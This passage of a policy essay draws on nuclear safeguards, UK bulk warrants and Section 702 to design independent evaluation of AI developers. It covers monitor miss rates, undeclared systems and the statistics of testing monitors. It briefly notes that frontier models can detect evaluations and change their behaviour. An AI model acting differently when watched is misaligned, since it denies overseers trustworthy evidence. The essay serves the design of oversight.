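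Both cases suggest that giving inspectors desks and laptops is not enough. The inspectors had access and some of the information, but they had no test they could use to work out what it meant. An AI developer could make a change like JPMorgan's new formula by replacing a monitor. If alerts then fall by half, evaluators should assume that the new monitor misses more than the old one until a comparison on the same sessions shows otherwise.

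Supervisors can also find a problem and fail to get it fixed. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 with 31 supervisory findings still open, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) likewise warns that embedded evaluations of AI may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions about development.

### Nuclear safeguards and undeclared sites

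The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons don't divert nuclear material to make them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges those countries to accept safeguards, and each signs its own agreement with the agency. The inspected state has a good deal of control over inspections. As Charnock and colleagues note, the agency needs the state's consent for each inspector, partly to protect industrial secrets, and the state's officials may accompany the inspectors. Routine inspections cover only agreed "strategic points" in facilities the state has declared.

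The weakness of inspecting only declared facilities became clear in Iraq. During the 1980s, inspectors regularly visited the declared facilities at Tuwaitha, a nuclear research centre near Baghdad, and reported that the material there was accounted for. Their reports were accurate about everything they were allowed to check, but after the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors learned that Iraq had been running a weapons programme in undeclared buildings, some of them on the same site.

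In 1997 the IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, which requires states to declare much more and lets inspectors visit other places on 24 hours' notice, or about two hours if they are already at the site. Inspectors may also take environmental samples, which can reveal undeclared work. But the protocol binds only states that accept it, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

An AI company's list of its systems is like a state's nuclear declaration. In OpenAI's pilot with Transluce, OpenAI approves the individual Transluce staff who will work on its tests and chooses which tests they see, so the pilot is closer to the nuclear safeguards of the 1980s than to the Additional Protocol. A right to examine "every system that decides which agent activity is recorded" is better, but evaluators would still need a way to find systems that the company forgot or left out. Billing records and electricity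 use can help reveal them, much as environmental samples can reveal undeclared uranium.

### Britain's two approvals

The United Kingdom's bulk warrants are the closest counterpart to Section 702. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister decides whether bulk interception is necessary and proportionate, and a judicial commissioner, a current or former senior judge, must approve the decision before the warrant takes effect. The warrant lasts six months. Its main purpose must be to obtain communications sent or received by people outside the British Islands.

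The Act is stricter than Section 702 about how collected material may be examined. Each warrant lists operational purposes, which must be more specific than "national security", and analysts may examine the material only for those purposes. The prime minister reviews the full list every year. To select the contents of messages to or from someone known to be in the British Islands, analysts generally need a separate warrant for that person, again from a minister and a judge. Many American reformers have been asking Congress for a similar warrant requirement since the FBI's searches came to light.

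Britain adopted the second approval after years of criticism of the old system, in which a minister alone could authorise bulk interception. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights held that the old system had violated the right to privacy. The court found that the system lacked independent approval, that applications didn't describe the kinds of selectors analysts would use, and that nobody had to authorise in advance the selectors linked to a particular person. Section 702's certifications would also fail the requirement to describe the kinds of selectors.

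MI5, the domestic security service, nevertheless broke the British rules for years. In January 2023 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about the intelligence agencies, found that from late 2014 until April 2019 MI5 had held people's data, some of it collected in bulk, without the storage and deletion controls the law required. Senior MI5 officials had known of serious problems well before they told the commissioner in February 2019. Meanwhile, ministers and judges had been relying on incorrect assurances when they approved warrants. The tribunal also criticised the Home Office for not asking more questions.

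The FISA Court made the same mistake with one approval instead of two when, before 2011, it approved the NSA's upstream collection based on inaccurate descriptions. A second approver has some value because it can disagree about the law or about whether an intrusion is worth it, but it does little to catch factual errors if both approvers read the same papers. In the AI version, money for a second approver would be better spent on engineers for the first.

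### Too slow or too broad

AI models change every month, which is a good objection to testing them only once a year. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that a system which passed an evaluation last month may behave differently today, and concludes that evaluation has to be continuous. A yearly permission makes continuous testing possible because nobody has to renegotiate access when a new model arrives. Section 702's yearly certifications likewise let analysts add selectors without seeking new permission each time.

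The objection has more force against the timing of reports. If a company changes its model monthly and its evaluators publish once a year, the latest published evidence will on average be six months and six models old, even if writing it up takes no time. Quarterly reports, which Charnock and colleagues recommend as a minimum, would cut the average age to a month and a half. Under a bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, licensed private verifiers would monitor the most powerful models continuously and report to the government at least twice a year, according to the Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*.

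The categories could also go out of date within a year if companies start using AI for work that nobody anticipated. Early reviews deal with part of this problem. Britain's six-month term would deal with more of it and be worth the extra paperwork for the first two or three years.

Broad categories also tend to expand, because people can read them more generously each time without amending them. An evaluator with permission to examine the safe use of agents may look at deadlines because rushed work is unsafe, then at staffing because it causes the deadlines, and then at the budget. Each step is reasonable, but by the end of the year she is auditing the company's finances. AI agents speed up this expansion, since an evaluator can ask one to follow every lead at once.

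At renewal, the approving body could use the evaluators' recorded reasons to check for drift. It could take requests from the first and last months, remove the dates, and have someone who wasn't involved judge how closely each fits its category. If the later ones fit worse, the wording needs tightening. A list of purposes like Britain's would also help, because an outsider could then ask what each search was for. Neither measure will stop drift that the approving body wants. Congress itself added drugs to what Section 702 covers, and a government that pays for evaluators may in time want them to look for things other than safety.

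### A model with a bad record

Many people will distrust any arrangement copied from a programme under which the FBI searched for information about protesters and political donors. A developer could use that distrust to refuse access, and customers might reasonably share it. Part of the answer is that designers can learn from the programme's long record of failure. Mistakes by the FBI and its overseers showed the need to test deletion programs and to count a click on a name as a search.

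That answer doesn't cover habits of secrecy, which already affect the government's review of AI. The White House has said it won't publish its framework for reviewing frontier models. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers and who has access to it. The Cato Institute (2026) accepts that officials must withhold details that would help someone plan a cyberattack. But it sees no justification for hiding the definition of a covered model or the evaluation criteria, and thinks hiding them makes the reviews less credible.

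A Semafor columnist offers a more innocent explanation, that the government has no finished method to hide yet. He may be right, but the companies and the public still have an interest in knowing that the method is unfinished.

Evaluators' access needs very little of Section 702's secrecy, since a developer already knows its own certification. The approving body can publish the categories, the access rules and every refusal, and withhold only passwords, unfixed flaws and similar details. If an AI version kept those documents secret, it would be fair to object to it for resembling Section 702.

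### Access is not evidence

The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states the most important objection. An evaluator may read every log a company has and still be unable to say whether the company is safe. The objection applies to every contract that lists an evaluator's permissions, and the Davis-Besse nuclear plant is a good illustration from another industry.

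Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, treats evaluations as experiments and recommends asking what the researchers measured and what claims that supports, two questions she learned to ask of scientific papers. Her example is a paper reporting that a treatment suppresses the production of a protein because treated cells contain less of it. But the cells might be making as much as ever and breaking it down faster. Similarly, if evaluators read 10,000 transcripts and find no deceptive plan, their result supports a claim about the model's written reasoning, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the model deceives people.

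Apollo Research proposes to build evaluations around verifying or falsifying particular safety claims by the developer. This is probably the best reply to Brookings, because a claim tells evaluators how much work is enough. Say a developer claims that its monitor misses fewer than one harmful session in 100. The evaluators stage 50 varied harmful sessions and the monitor catches them all, which sounds impressive. A monitor that missed exactly one in 100 would do equally well with probability

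0.99^50 ≈ 0.61.

To bring that below 5%, they need 299 sessions without a miss. Both tests use the same access, but only the larger one would be good evidence for the claim.

A developer may choose claims that are easy to prove, so evaluators should be able to add claims of their own. When they request access, they should also state which result would count against the developer.

Some doubt that evidence of this kind will be available for much longer. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six systems of oversight, from sentencing software to voluntary commitments by AI companies. The problem with the simplest software is trade secrecy, which disclosure can fix. But frontier models can detect an evaluation and change their behaviour, and Rost argues that full access to weights and training logs doesn't resolve this.

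Rost is right that access alone isn't enough, but goes too far in concluding that transparency "stops being the right remedy". Evaluators can't compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary work unless they are given records of that work. Rost concedes that one person made all the ratings, and that the six cases can't show whether oversight of frontier AI is weak because the models are capable or because companies designed weak arrangements.

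### Credit that developers haven't earned

A company with evaluators in its offices can tell customers and legislators that independent experts are watching it. Aswad (2026) asks in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* whether Anthropic's approach will produce meaningful oversight. Huo (2026) reports widespread questions about the science and the evaluators' independence in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

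*Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the harshest version of the objection. It argues that evaluators are subordinates who depend on the companies for access, and that they cooperate happily until a result requires something the developer won't like. The post also examines Apollo Research's plan for how evaluations would reduce risk, which assumed that regulations would require independent audits and action after a worrying result. It concludes that, since no such regulations existed, evaluations were drawing effort away from getting them passed.

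The first assumption is slowly coming true, because Illinois will require audits from 2028, but the second mostly isn't. The Obernolte-Trahan bill would change that by letting a state or federal attorney general ask a court to block a model that a verifier considers too dangerous to release. It is less clear that evaluations draw effort away from legislation. The bill's supporters credit METR, Apollo Research and Transluce with the strongest independent work, and legislators would find it harder to require an inspection that nobody had ever carried out. But evaluators take up time and money that campaigners could have used, and a company can point to the evaluators when arguing that a law is unnecessary.

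Apollo's right to explain publicly what it couldn't examine at OpenAI limits the damage, but most customers will see only the announcement. American banks are forbidden to disclose the ratings examiners give them, so no bank can advertise a good one. That would be a poor rule for AI because the public needs the findings. A contract could instead bar the developer from describing a certification as a sign of safety, and require any statement about the evaluators to link to their latest report. The approver's document should state only that evaluators may examine certain systems until a certain date.

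### What other systems do better

The nuclear rule on entry, which lets a resident inspector arrive unannounced, suits an AI company much better than a Section 702 directive does. Under a directive, the company retrieves the material. That is tolerable when the material concerns somebody else, but an AI developer would be retrieving evidence about itself. Evaluators should therefore be able to go to the system themselves, without notice.

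Nuclear and banking regulators also have clearer power to act on what their inspectors find. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can order a reactor to shut down the same day, whereas a FISA Court judge gives the government 30 days to correct faulty procedures. A regulator may hesitate to use such power, as the Commission did at Davis-Besse, but embedded evaluators don't have it at all.

The Additional Protocol is better at finding what the inspected party left out. Section 702 has no equivalent of a soil sample.

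Britain's system does better than Section 702 on the length of authorizations, the stated purposes and searches for individuals. Its judicial commissioners also have inspectors who visit the agencies, though they took years to learn of MI5's failures. The British rule on searches for individuals is the one to copy first. Under it, evaluators would have standing permission to examine the developer's systems but would need separate approval to select records by a customer's or an employee's name.
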